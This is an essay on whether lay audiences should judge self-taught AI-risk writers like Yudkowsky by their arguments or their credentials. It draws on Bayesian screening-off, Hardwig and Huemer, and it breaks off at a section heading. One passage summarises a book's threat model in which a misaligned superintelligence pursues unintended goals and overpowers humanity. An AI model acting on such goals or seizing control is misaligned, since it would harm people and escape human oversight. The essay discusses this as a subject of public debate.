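# Argument versus credentials: rationalist norms and public trust in self-taught AI risk writers

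## Self-taught writers on AI risk and the audience that checks credentials

Some of the most widely read warnings about artificial intelligence come from people with no degree or university post in the subject. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who left school after the eighth grade and has argued for some twenty years that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. He is also the founding figure of the rationalist community, which formed around his essays and the internet forum LessWrong. People in this community believe a claim should be judged on the reasons for it, regardless of who makes it. Most people who hear the warnings cannot check the technical reasons behind them, so they look at what the speaker studied, where he has worked and who vouches for him.

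In this dispute, a credential is a publicly checkable sign of competence, such as a degree, a post, a prize or a job at a leading laboratory. Authority is the weight a speaker's word carries apart from the reasons behind it, and deference means believing something because a better-placed person believes it. The object-level argument is the reasons for or against the claim itself, rather than the reasons for trusting whoever makes it. A self-taught writer is someone who writes on AI risk without a degree or academic post in a relevant field.

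### The community and the institute

In 2006 Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about forming more accurate beliefs despite overconfidence and wishful thinking. According to LessWrong's own short history, Yudkowsky moved to that new site in 2009 and seeded it with the Sequences, a series of daily posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. More than 300 of them came out as an ebook in 2015 under the title *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The forum became so quiet in 2015 and 2016 that some declared it dead, but it recovered after a team under Oliver Habryka rebuilt it in 2017. The community also reads and writes elsewhere, especially on Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten* (formerly *Slate Star Codex*). It overlaps with AI safety research and with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to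 do the most good with limited money and time, and its members disagree about its boundaries.

The Sequences are lessons in how to think, written by a man with no high-school diploma and no formal training in any of the fields they draw on. Readers who learned from him how to weigh evidence have, in practice, already decided that he didn't need the diploma. That probably explains some of the community's impatience with questions about credentials, apart from the arguments its members give.

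In 2010 Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial of more than 600,000 words that he hoped would introduce readers to rationalist thinking. In a 2025 New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, republished by DT Next as *DoomsdAI*, Kevin Roose writes that he routinely meets employees of top AI companies who tell him, a little sheepishly, that the book inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky's name therefore already carries weight with one audience inside the industry, but he lacks that standing with everyone else.

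Yudkowsky's institutional base is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI, he founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years he had concluded that such an AI would not share human values unless someone found out how to give them to it. The institute turned most of its research towards this problem, which researchers now call alignment. It took its present name in 2013 and worked for some years on the mathematical foundations of alignment, but by 2020 its leaders no longer expected that work to succeed in time.

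A sceptic can find reasons for both trust and doubt in this history. The institute dropped its founding purpose when its founder came to think that purpose dangerous, as one would hope of people who claim to follow arguments. But at about twenty he was also confident enough to start an organisation based on what he now regards as a disastrous mistake.

Credentials became a pressing issue when MIRI's audience changed. For most of its history, MIRI worked mainly with researchers, and its founder wrote for people willing to read long technical essays. After ChatGPT made extinction risk a public topic in 2023, the institute shifted much of its effort to addressing policymakers and the general public. It now asks people unfamiliar with its work to accept that the default outcome of the present course is human extinction, and that AI development should stop altogether until someone has solved alignment.

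### The two authors and their book

Yudkowsky was born in Chicago in 1979. Chronic illness ended his schooling, and he attended neither high school nor college. He read science fiction, taught himself computer science and joined an online group of futurists called the Extropians. MIRI claims to have been the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem. If so, nobody could have held a degree in alignment when he took it up. He also has no degree in a related field, such as computer science or mathematics.

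Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author, has a more ordinary background and should not be called self-taught. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and economics at George Washington University in 2011. *Nate Soares*, his staff biography at MIRI, lists engineering jobs at Microsoft and Google, a research post at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and contract work for the Department of Defense. He left Google for MIRI in 2014 and was the main author of its 2015 research agenda. The biography lists no doctorate or university post, so an academic might still count him an outsider, but he has the training and employment record of a professional software engineer.

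Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025 and reached the New York Times best-seller list. It is about artificial superintelligence, an AI that would exceed every human at almost every mental task. No such system exists, and the authors give no date for one. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lays out their argument, which starts from how engineers make present systems. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave, so such systems are "grown, not crafted". Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. These wants may not be the ones the engineers intended, just as evolution favoured humans who survived and reproduced, and humans ended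 up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would see little use in keeping people around. It would win a conflict with them because it could think thousands of times faster, copy itself in minutes and discover technologies they cannot foresee. Engineers cannot learn from a failed attempt, because the failure might appear only once the system is strong enough to do irreparable damage. The authors conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they call for an international treaty to shut down research that leads to one.

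A reader without technical training can follow every sentence of that argument but will find it harder to check, because each step rests on a judgement about how machines that do not yet exist would behave, and those judgements draw partly on analogies (to evolution, chess and space probes) and partly on knowledge of how the training works.

### What a listener can check

Readers who check credentials can look for several signs of competence, and each certifies something different. A degree shows that a university taught someone a subject and examined them on it. An academic post shows that specialists also chose them over other candidates. A prize reflects a jury's judgment of finished work, and it usually comes late. A job at a leading laboratory probably counts for more in AI than in most sciences, because companies build the strongest systems. It suggests both skill and inside knowledge,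 but it also gives the holder a stake in the company's success. In an endorsement, someone with standing vouches for someone who may lack it.

The credentials of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, are easy to check. He earned a doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, with a thesis on training neural networks, and he worked at Google Brain. Even a listener who doesn't know what a neural network is can see that he works in the field. The book's authors have patchier credentials.

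| Kind of credential | Yudkowsky | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | None | Bachelor's in computer science and economics |
| Academic post | None in his biography | None in his biography |
| Prize | None in his biography | None in his biography |
| Job at a major laboratory or technology company | None in his biography; co-founded MIRI | Engineer at Microsoft and Google |
| Endorsement or recognition by others | TIME's 2023 list of influential people in AI; chapters in academic anthologies; praise from Sam Altman | Press interviews; conference panels with leaders of the field |

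Recognition of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no degree, can reflect his influence or the quality of his work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and has suggested that he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. This is evidence of Yudkowsky's influence but not of his conclusion, since Altman runs the kind of company that Yudkowsky wants shut down. A place on a magazine's list of influential people is also evidence only of influence. Among the items in MIRI's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, his chapters in *The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* and *Global Catastrophic Risks* come nearest to a judgement of quality, because academic editors chose to print them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also discuss his proposals in their standard undergraduate textbook on AI, which is about as much academic recognition as a writer without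 a degree can expect.

Some listeners apply their own standard in place of formal credentials. Roose does not accept the more extreme parts of the case and puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 per cent, but he gives the two authors some weight because they have thought about the subject "far longer than most". Publishers know what buyers recognise. Hachette Book Group's *Nate Soares*, the author's note for customers, mentions Microsoft and Google early and omits his bachelor's degree.

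### Two requests that talk past each other

In an invented example of the clash, a self-taught writer gives an hour-long talk at a public library on why superintelligent AI would end in disaster. An accountant in the audience tells him she doesn't believe it, and he asks which step is wrong. She doesn't know, and asks why she should listen to him about a subject he never studied. He replies that his studies don't matter because she can inspect every step herself. She says that she does the books for a chain of bakeries and wouldn't recognize a bad step.

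When a reader asks a self-taught writer about his credentials, he thinks she is changing the subject. Whether anyone can control a superintelligence depends on facts about computers and training methods, and those facts would be the same whatever degrees he held. If his answer didn't impress her, she still wouldn't have found a fault in his argument. He also can't produce a degree on the spot, so her demand seems to him a way to end the discussion without considering the argument.

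The accountant thinks it is odd that the writer asks her to find the flaw in his argument. She has no training for the task, yet he counts her failure as evidence that he is right. If she believed every argument she couldn't refute, she would agree with whoever spoke to her last. She has seen clients enter ruinous tax schemes because they couldn't find the flaw in the promoter's explanation. She would never ask a client to check her accounts by looking for the wrong entry, because clients rely on her licence.

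Both may be right, because he is asking whether the claim is true and she is asking what a person who cannot tell should believe about it. His request is fair to make of some people. Kraus, who writes about AI for a living, took it up and named the points he thinks the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over.

In the 2016 interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan introduced Yudkowsky as a man who never attended college and whose writings "exude the arrogance of the autodidact", though Horgan counted this as part of the charm. Horgan asked why it was wrong to call the Singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence, an escapist fantasy. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered.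 He thought the real issue was what happens when an AI improves itself and the improvement allows it to find another one *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the gains snowball into superintelligence; if it is below 1, they fizzle out. On his account, the value of *k* depends on the algorithms and not on the character of the people who worry about it. He compared this to deciding whether there are goblins in a closet, where the sensible method is to open the closet and look.

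Horgan had asked about motives, which are poor evidence about *k*. Training may be better evidence, since someone who has spent years on algorithms is presumably more likely than an accountant to guess it well. The closet comparison also assumes that anyone can look inside, but the accountant can't check *k* herself.

A critic in The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* also admits that, however hard he tries, he cannot forget that the book comes from the community that produced Roko's Basilisk, a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a vengeful future AI. On the rationalist side, Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* applies the community's rule of judging arguments rather than credentials to Pinker, a celebrated psychologist. Alexander answers Pinker's four arguments for doubting the danger in order. To the argument that intelligence is not a single quantity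 that can simply keep rising, he replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word. He also writes that he would enjoy watching Pinker try to square what he had written with his "status as one of America's top public intellectuals". Alexander gives Pinker no benefit of the doubt for his eminence and, if anything, holds him to a higher standard because of it.

The clash raises three questions. The first is which habit is right, and for whom, since an engineer who can follow the training methods is in a different position from the accountant. The second is whether the clash itself makes the self-taught writers look arrogant, or their community look like a cult, to people who might otherwise have listened. The third is what the writers have done to win the trust of an audience that starts by asking who they are.

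## The rationalist case for judging the argument and not the speaker

The writer at the library told the accountant that his studies didn't matter, because she could inspect every step for herself. Yudkowsky published the best-known defence of that reply, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, in December 2007. Its title has become a slogan in the rationalist community. Posts or comments on LessWrong have linked to the essay every year since, and a Sequences reading group linked to it for a session in April 2026. Yudkowsky's claim in the essay is more careful than the slogan, and his readers often drop the conditions he attaches.

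### Two pairs of speakers

Yudkowsky begins with a listener called Arthur, who hears two surprising claims about rocks. One comes from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Neither gives any reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90 per cent likely to be true and Charles's 10 per cent. Yudkowsky doesn't fault him for this, because the speaker's standing is evidence when a listener has nothing else to go on.

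Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics. David explains his in detail, with references, while Ernie offers a weak argument that requires several leaps of faith. Each says his explanation is the best he could give to anyone. Arthur again assigns a probability of 90 per cent to David's claim and 10 per cent to Ernie's.

The two cases look symmetrical, since standing persuades Arthur in one and argument persuades him in the other. To show that they differ, Yudkowsky fills in the missing half of each. Barry and Charles now present equally good technical cases, and Arthur looks up the references and finds that they hold. David and Ernie have about the same credentials; perhaps both are physicists or both are clowns. David still has a great advantage over Ernie, but Barry now has at best a minor one over Charles. Knowing who is speaking does not remove a listener's need to hear the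 argument, but it adds very little once the listener knows the argument fully.

Ernie's weak argument counts against his claim because he has assured us that he held nothing back. If he had a stronger argument in reserve, the weak one would be little evidence against the claim. Similarly, a job reference that praises only the candidate's punctuality hurts him, because the reader assumes that the referee would have mentioned any talent. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn has studied this effect, known from the phrase "damned by faint praise". In a simple Bayesian model, where people revise probabilities as evidence arrives, positive information can apparently only raise belief. Her work adds epistemic closure to the model, roughly the assumption that whatever the source left out doesn't exist, and the revised model fits experimental data well. A ten-minute interview may leave out a writer's best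 arguments, so someone who has heard a writer on AI risk only in that setting should be slow to count a weak argument against him.

### The slippery sidewalk

Arthur's numbers were the same in both cases, so something else must explain why a speaker's standing and argument affect his belief differently once he has both. Suppose he would give a claim a 90 per cent probability after learning one fact, and 9 per cent after learning another. Yudkowsky asks what he should believe after learning both. The two figures are not enough to answer this, because the answer depends on how the facts are connected.

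In the essay's example, the claim is that a sidewalk is slippery, and the two facts are that the sprinkler is running and that it is night. The sprinkler runs for ten minutes at a time, and the sidewalk is slippery from one minute after the sprinkler starts until just after it stops. The chance of a slippery sidewalk while the sprinkler is on is therefore 90 per cent. The sprinkler is on for 10 per cent of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9 per cent (10 per cent of 90 per cent).

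Now he looks out of the window at night and sees the sprinkler running. The right answer is 90 per cent, and not some compromise between 90 and 9. The hour mattered to him only as a clue to whether the sprinkler was on, and he can see that it is. If P(A | B) stands for the probability of A given B, then

P(slippery | night, sprinkler) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

Knowing about the sprinkler makes the hour irrelevant to whether the sidewalk is slippery, a relation called screening off. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes his definition from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. C screens off B from A if B on its own makes A more probable but makes no further difference to someone who already knows C. He gives the example of a detective who dusts for fingerprints because they would show that the suspect was at the scene. If she already knows that he was there when the crime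 happened, she learns nothing more about his guilt from the prints.

### From the sidewalk to the experts

Yudkowsky draws the sidewalk as a chain in which each arrow stands for a cause:

Night → Sprinkler → Slippery

He is relying here on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose books give rules for reading off such a diagram which facts become irrelevant once one knows others. (He offers only half a demonstration and tells readers that they can take the rest on his personal authority, or look it up.) For experts he draws this:

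Truth → Argument Goodness → Expert Belief

If a claim is true, it tends to have good arguments in its favour, and experts notice those arguments and change their minds. Yudkowsky adds "In theory!" An outsider who sees only the expert's belief can reason backwards along the chain. Something must have convinced the expert, even if the outsider has no idea what, and the existence of good evidence suggests that the claim is true. If the outsider can see the argument itself, the expert's belief has nothing further to tell him:

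P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The backward reasoning can fail, because evidence that there is evidence for a claim does not always support the claim. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, accepts such exceptions and shows that the inference holds under a screening-off condition. Suppose a claim is 90 per cent likely if a good argument for it exists and 10 per cent likely if none does, and an outsider at first thinks the two cases equally likely. He gives the claim 50 per cent. He then learns that an expert believes it, which raises his confidence that a good argument exists to 80 per cent. If the expert's belief bears on the claim only through the argument, he should now give the claim 0.8 × 90 plus 0.2 × 10, or 74 per cent. If he then reads the argument and finds it good, he moves to 90 per cent, and the expert's agreement adds nothing more.

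The same assumption that lets an argument replace an expert's judgment also justifies trusting the expert when a reader can't assess the argument. In Yudkowsky's model, the accountant and the writer both reason correctly and differ only in how much of the chain each can see.

### Where the rule stops

Yudkowsky's first condition is that Arthur knows enough to understand the technical arguments. Otherwise, he writes, they are "just impressive noises", and whether Arthur believes them will depend a great deal on the speaker's authority. In the comments on *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he called it a mistake to believe a non-expert's plausible verbal argument over mathematics one can't understand. He also wrote that people should not apply his advice to global warming, because so many observations bear on it that anyone who tries to check the evidence on their own will do even worse than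 someone who tries to decide which authority to trust.

A listener may fully understand an argument and still not know of important evidence that it leaves out. Good authorities are more likely to know of any evidence against a claim, while a less knowledgeable speaker may reason well from the facts he has and miss one that refutes him. Suppose an amateur historian dates a letter to 1790 from the handwriting and the names in it, and his reasoning from that evidence is sound. An archivist recognises the paper and knows that the mill that made it opened in 1820. Nobody could discover this by studying the amateur's argument more closely, because the argument doesn't include any facts about the mill.

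Readers also have to judge how strong each step of an argument is. Few arguments reduce to pure mathematics, and Yudkowsky grants that an expert's sense of a step's strength may rest on intuitions that nobody can copy without the same thirty years of experience. Much of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on such judgments, including the claim that a machine trained on hard tasks comes to want things.

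Yudkowsky applies this last concession to himself. E. T. Jaynes was a physicist and one of the leading writers on Bayesian probability. Yudkowsky thinks people should give slightly more credence to a statement by Jaynes on that subject than to the same statement by Yudkowsky, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But this advantage holds only when other things are equal, and a stronger argument can easily outweigh it. Yudkowsky mentions that he has found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books, "because algebra trumps authority".

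The rule works best in cases like the algebra example, where anyone competent can check the whole correction and no outside information matters. In full, the rule is that listeners should give experts' standing little further weight if they can follow the reasoning, have heard everything the experts rely on, and can judge the steps about as well as the experts can. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that these circumstances are very rare. He wrote that only a few technical fields offer full technical cases to a large group able to understand them, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them.

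Yudkowsky called this "surely true" and fell back on a rule of thumb. He said that people by default give too much credence to authority where they could partly evaluate the argument, and that experts follow the herd and overlook mathematical errors, so it is wiser to rely harder on argument wherever one can. He gave no data in the exchange for this claim about how people usually err. One reply doubted that people lean either way overall. Another said that people cite whichever of authority or argument favours them. In 2024 another commenter argued that people now err in the other direction, because popular cranks are more persuasive than experts and their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details. The general advice to rely harder on argument depends on who is right about how people err, and the probability theory can't settle that.

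### The Wright brothers and Lord Kelvin

In his next essay, *Hug the Query*, Yudkowsky turned the formal result into advice to look for evidence as close as possible to the question. The Wright brothers were bicycle makers who claimed their plane would fly. Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists of his time, was incredulous. Anyone who compares only their standing will side with Kelvin. But a person who can follow the Wrights' calculations, and finds that Kelvin offers only incredulity in response, has little reason left to care who is more eminent. Someone who sees the plane fly does not need the calculations either.

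The story illustrates screening off very well. It is weaker as evidence that people should bet on outsiders, because everyone now knows how it ended, and nobody tells such stories about the inventors whose calculations were wrong. It also depends on a test flight, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not allow an equivalent test. Their audience has only the calculations to judge, and these are much less complete than those for a wing. Nobody can measure the *k* from Yudkowsky's interview with Horgan for a machine that doesn't exist.

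The two essays did not persuade everyone in the community. When LessWrong reran the Sequences in 2011, a reader of *Seq Rerun Argument Screens Off Authority* contrasted them with Hanson's "outside view", which gives heavy weight to what most other people think. The reader summed up that view as the question of who you are to think that your mere evidence outweighs everyone else's opinions. Two founders of the blog where the Sequences began were therefore already disagreeing about whether to rely on argument or defer to others.

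### What the arrows take for granted

One commenter liked Yudkowsky's conclusion but found nothing in the essay to support it. The commenter wrote that rearranging some of the words would give an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. Yudkowsky had drawn the arrows so that evidence makes experts believe things, which assumed the point he had to demonstrate.

Yudkowsky answered that the arrows were an obvious first approximation, especially to how belief ought to work. He suggested imagining that somebody intervenes. Giving a physical theory's supporters more authority wouldn't make the theory true, and it wouldn't make the arguments for it any better. An expert's support may make the arguments look better to onlookers, but they are then reasoning from effect to cause, as when a slippery sidewalk makes someone think that it has rained. He was willing to add noise and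 bias as further influences on what experts believe:

Truth → Argument → Expert Belief ← Noise, Bias

Extra arrows of that sort make the expert's belief a poorer guide, which strengthens the case for looking at the argument.

He is right that expert opinion doesn't create facts, but the direction of the arrows matters less here than either of them supposed. The arrows run towards the claim in question in the sidewalk chain and away from it in the expert chain, yet screening off works in both. It depends on the argument being in the middle of the chain, with no path around it. This is plausible if "argument" means everything that persuaded the experts. But a listener hears only what he has been told, and another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky uses "argument" for both. The table compares Yudkowsky's diagram with three others that could hold when the argument is only what the listener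 has heard.

| Diagram | What has to be true | What it means for a listener who has heard the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Truth → Argument → Expert Belief | The argument contains everything that convinced the expert | The expert's opinion adds nothing |
| Truth → Expert Belief → Argument | The expert judges first and writes down reasons afterwards | The argument adds nothing to the expert's opinion |
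| Truth → Argument ← Speaker's skill | A skilled speaker can make a false claim sound good | The speaker's skill is a reason to discount the argument |
| Truth → Argument → Expert Belief, with a second path from Truth to Expert Belief | The expert also has evidence that nobody has put into the argument | The expert's opinion still counts |

A radiologist who recognises a tumour at a glance and then lists a few features in her report fits the second diagram. A colleague who reads only the report knows less than she does, so here the commenter's reversed slogan is correct. Weatherson argues against a related thesis about a person's own thinking, that once she reaches a judgement, it replaces the evidence behind it. Suppose she and someone she regards as her equal draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If judgements replaced evidence, she could only count one opinion on each side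 and suspend belief. But she still has the evidence and can see that he has misapplied it, which gives her a reason to stop regarding him as her equal. This supports Yudkowsky's side, but only for someone who has the evidence and reads it correctly. Weatherson also allows that a rational, well-informed person's judgement can be a good reason for others to believe the same thing.

The third diagram has the same shape as an example in Yudkowsky's essay. Two dice are independent, so rolling a six on the first doesn't help you predict the second. But if you also know that they add up to seven, you know the second shows a one. Similarly, an argument may sound convincing because its conclusion is true or because the speaker can make almost anything sound convincing. If you learn that he is an unusually gifted persuader, the fact that he convinced you is weaker evidence that he is right. A person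 who can check every step doesn't have this problem, because she can judge the argument directly. Anyone who can check only some of the steps still has a reason to ask about the speaker after hearing the argument.

Suppose a listener starts out undecided, with odds of one to one. He understands a published argument fully and correctly judges that it makes the claim four times as likely as its denial, which puts him at 80 per cent. He then learns that a group of specialists has read the same argument, has also seen unpublished results, and rejects the claim. If they would be three times as likely to reject it when it is false as when it is true, the odds fall to four to three, or about 57 per cent. A listener who judged only the argument would stay at 80 per cent. He would have read the argument correctly but ignored the evidence that the specialists' rejection gives about the unpublished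 results.

People who work at the leading AI laboratories are like those specialists, because they know unpublished results that a self-taught writer can't include in his argument. Their stake in their companies may also bias them, which is the effect Yudkowsky's arrow for bias represents. A listener therefore has reason to give their opinion some weight even after reading the book, but less than their knowledge alone would deserve.

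Some rationalists have made a similar point about writing in general. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), TsviBT argued that "text does not screen off thought", because two identical texts may come from different thinking and readers care about the mind behind the words. TsviBT concluded that people should not share text produced by a large language model (LLM) as if a person had written it. A commenter replied that if a future model wrote a proof that a computer could check, its authorship would hardly matter. Both seem right about the texts they have in mind. A formal proof contains everything relevant to its conclusion, but the case for AI doom is closer to an essay, whose readers have to trust that its author has considered much that isn't on the page.

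### Practices in place of credentials

A community that gives little weight to degrees still needs some protection against confident people who are wrong. Rationalist writers rely on several habits that each make it easier for a stranger to catch an error.

One rationalist norm is to state probabilities. A writer who says that something "might" happen can never be wrong, but if he gives ten separate events an 80 per cent chance each, readers can check whether about eight of them happen. A stated probability also shows readers how much a new fact should lower the writer's confidence.

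In a public bet, two people who disagree name a sum, a date and the event that decides the winner, so each has to say what would prove them wrong. Bets also make bluffing expensive, since someone who stakes 100 dollars at even odds on an event he privately thinks only 30 per cent likely expects to lose 40 dollars on average. Bets on extinction are awkward because the winner couldn't collect, but the sceptic can pay at once and the pessimist can repay a larger sum later if humanity survives.

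Some writers also publish their mistakes, and readers help find them. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay that its last diagram, which places the argument between truth and expert belief, was wrong in the printed edition of the Sequences and had caused some confusion. Inside the community, a list of corrections is a sign of honesty, but an accountant who found one on a stranger's website might reasonably conclude that the stranger makes a lot of mistakes.

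Open comment threads address the problem of counterevidence that a reader doesn't know, because one of several thousand other readers may know it and post it. Hanson's objection still appears directly below the essay it criticises. This works only if critics keep commenting, and one commenter on the forum complained that more than one excellent critic of AI pessimism had cut back on writing there because it was gruelling and unrewarding.

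The forum's moderators have also banned a persistent critic, Said Achmiz. *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* argues that the ban contradicts LessWrong's stated values. Its author concedes that Achmiz is not kind or compassionate but values him as a check on sloppy thinking: "If I can't explain it to Said Achmiz, I probably don't understand it." A participant on the other side of the dispute over harsh criticism wrote that they are more willing to comment when certain kinds of thread are absent. If so, the threads that expose the most errors may also drive away people who would have caught other errors.

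People also disagree about whether critics should have to show good work of their own. *Critic contributions are logically irrelevant*, a LessWrong post from July 2025, applies the 2007 rule to critics and argues that a critic's own output has no bearing on whether his criticism is correct. One commenter objected that readers who care about correctness can care about other things too. Another pointed out that criticism takes less effort to write than to check. Forum moderators and readers with little time have to decide whose arguments to read before knowing which of them are good. The speaker's past work helps them decide, even though it doesn't determine whether his next argument is correct.

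## The case for deferring to people with credentials

Yudkowsky thought listeners could rely on a speaker's standing when they couldn't follow the argument, but he considered this second best. The philosopher John Hardwig thinks that nearly everyone, including scientists, can't follow the arguments for nearly everything they believe, and that a rational person should accept this.

### Believing without the evidence

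In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. After his struggles with freshman calculus, he also suspects that he could never follow the evidence for relativity, however long he tried.

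If beliefs based on expert authority are rational, people must be able to have good reasons for a belief without having evidence that it is true. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p. A patient, for example, has reasons to think that her cardiologist has done the necessary inquiry. Those reasons are about the cardiologist, so learning that he accepts a medical claim doesn't strengthen the medical evidence for it. A chain of people who trust one another must end with someone who has that evidence. Hardwig thinks the patient's belief is rational even if she couldn't understand the evidence, because otherwise people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture learned more.

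He therefore rejects the advice to think for oneself, at least as a general policy. Anyone can study one subject and stop depending on its experts, but someone who tried this for every subject would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". A layman can raise objections, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good, so he may have to accept that an objection fails while it still looks sound to him. This counts against the writer's request at the library, because the accountant's failure to find a wrong step is very little evidence that the argument is sound, and her opinion wouldn't be much better evidence if she thought she had found one.

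Hardwig's main example from science is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then searched more than two million pictures for 47 events involving charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article, so they trusted one another as laymen trust experts.

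Hardwig allows a layman to refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layman than to other experts, who can test a biased colleague's argument. If the best experts disagree, the layman should suspend belief or admit that he is choosing on a non-rational basis.

For Hardwig, an expert is someone who has made a sustained, prolonged and systematic inquiry. A credential is only a clue that someone has done so. Yudkowsky has spent more than twenty years on the dangers of AI, so his admirers could cite Hardwig in his favour. His critics could reply that his inquiry was not systematic. They could also point out that Hardwig expects experts to be more accurate only where inquiry is an effective way to find the answer, and it is uncertain whether this is true of questions about machines that nobody has built.

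### Huemer's argument against working it out oneself

Hardwig's target is a person who tries to be independent about everything. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a similar case about single public controversies, such as gun control. Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compares three strategies. Credulity means adopting the view of most experts, scepticism means suspending judgement at once, and critical thinking means assessing the arguments for oneself and giving no weight to who endorses them. That last strategy is very close to the rationalist rule. His argument runs roughly as follows:

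1. A person looking into a controversy wants a true belief or, failing that, wants to avoid a false one.
2. If she can use only one of two methods, she should use the more reliable. Nobody would choose a measuring device that is right 60 per cent of the time over one that is right 80 per cent of the time, even if the worse device were her own eyes.
3. Experts are intelligent and well informed and have spent a long time on the issue, while she has no exceptional advantages. Any one expert is therefore no more likely to be wrong than she is, and the experts as a body are even less likely to be.
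4. If the experts agree, thinking for herself will bring her to their answer, which gains her nothing, to a different answer, which is probably false, or to no answer, in which case she has probably missed a truth.
5. If the experts disagree, people with more advantages than she has are not reliable on this question, so she probably isn't either.
6. She should therefore accept the experts' view if they agree and suspend judgement if they don't.

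Huemer adds a puzzle for teachers. Suppose an ordinary undergraduate who has passed a critical thinking course studies a hard question in moral philosophy and reports his conclusion. Few professors would adopt it on his word. But if his method isn't reliable enough to persuade them, it is unclear why he should accept the conclusion himself.

Huemer doubts that an ordinary reader would gain much by compromising and weighing her own reading of the evidence along with the experts' opinions. He thinks her impression would deserve so little weight that the gain would be tiny, and since people tend to overrate their own impressions, she would probably end up worse off. The philosopher Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, replies that critical thinking has a value beyond reliability, because people form a critical identity through it. That may be a good reason for the accountant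 to think about AI, but it doesn't settle what she should believe.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and part of that premise is true by definition. Huemer defines experts as intelligent and well informed, and he assumes an ordinary reader. Neither assumption guarantees that intelligence and study lead to the truth on a particular question. Intelligence and study plainly help in medicine, partly because doctors find out whether their patients recover. Where nobody learns who was right, long study may make people more fluent without making them much more accurate.

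Lay readers following a published controversy are also better placed than a patient diagnosing herself, because they can read the arguments that experts on each side have written. Their main remaining disadvantage is that they are less skilled than experts at judging those arguments.

Huemer admits that critical thinking may work better than deferring to experts if a question is fairly easy and many experts, perhaps from bias, haven't seriously tried to answer it by weighing the evidence. He cites the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's argument that intelligence can make bias worse, since clever people are better at finding reasons for what they want to believe. But he insists that a reader needs grounds for thinking ordinary people are less biased than experts, not just the possibility that experts are biased. A reader who owns no shares in an AI laboratory may still find the idea of extinction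 too strange or too frightening to consider fairly.

The premise seems safe for claims about how engineers train present systems. It is much weaker for claims about what a superintelligence would do. Huemer's fifth premise probably applies there instead, and he would tell the reader to suspend judgement. Suspending judgement would hardly be reassuring, since a person who has no idea whether a technology would kill everyone has reason to worry about it.

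### A warning from inside the community

Scott Alexander reached a similar view from the rationalist side in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he posted in January 2013 and later reposted on Slate Star Codex. In the essay, a friend in business complains that he can't find people with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thinks anyone who hears a valid argument should accept its conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander nodded along, and only hours later realised that this "would be a terrible idea". He thinks he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person, who would be unwise to change his beliefs every time he lost.

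The accountant's clients with ruinous tax schemes had the skill that the friend was looking for. How much a convincing argument should change a listener's mind depends on how often false claims also come with arguments she would find convincing. Suppose she would be convinced by the arguments for 90 per cent of true claims and 80 per cent of false ones. If she thinks a claim is 5 per cent likely and then hears a convincing case for it, her estimate should rise to only about 5.6 per cent. If she would be convinced by only 10 per cent of false claims, it should rise to about 32 per cent. A talk that gives her almost no evidence can therefore be strong evidence to an engineer who would be convinced by far fewer false claims.

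Alexander's warning applies to the rationalists' own best work. An untrained reader should be slow to accept a well-made argument that AI will kill everyone when it was written by people who have practised arguing for decades. But someone who is never persuaded by an argument can't correct a mistake that everyone around her shares. A person who adopts Alexander's policy also still needs a way to decide whom to believe.

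### Choosing between a professor and a self-taught writer

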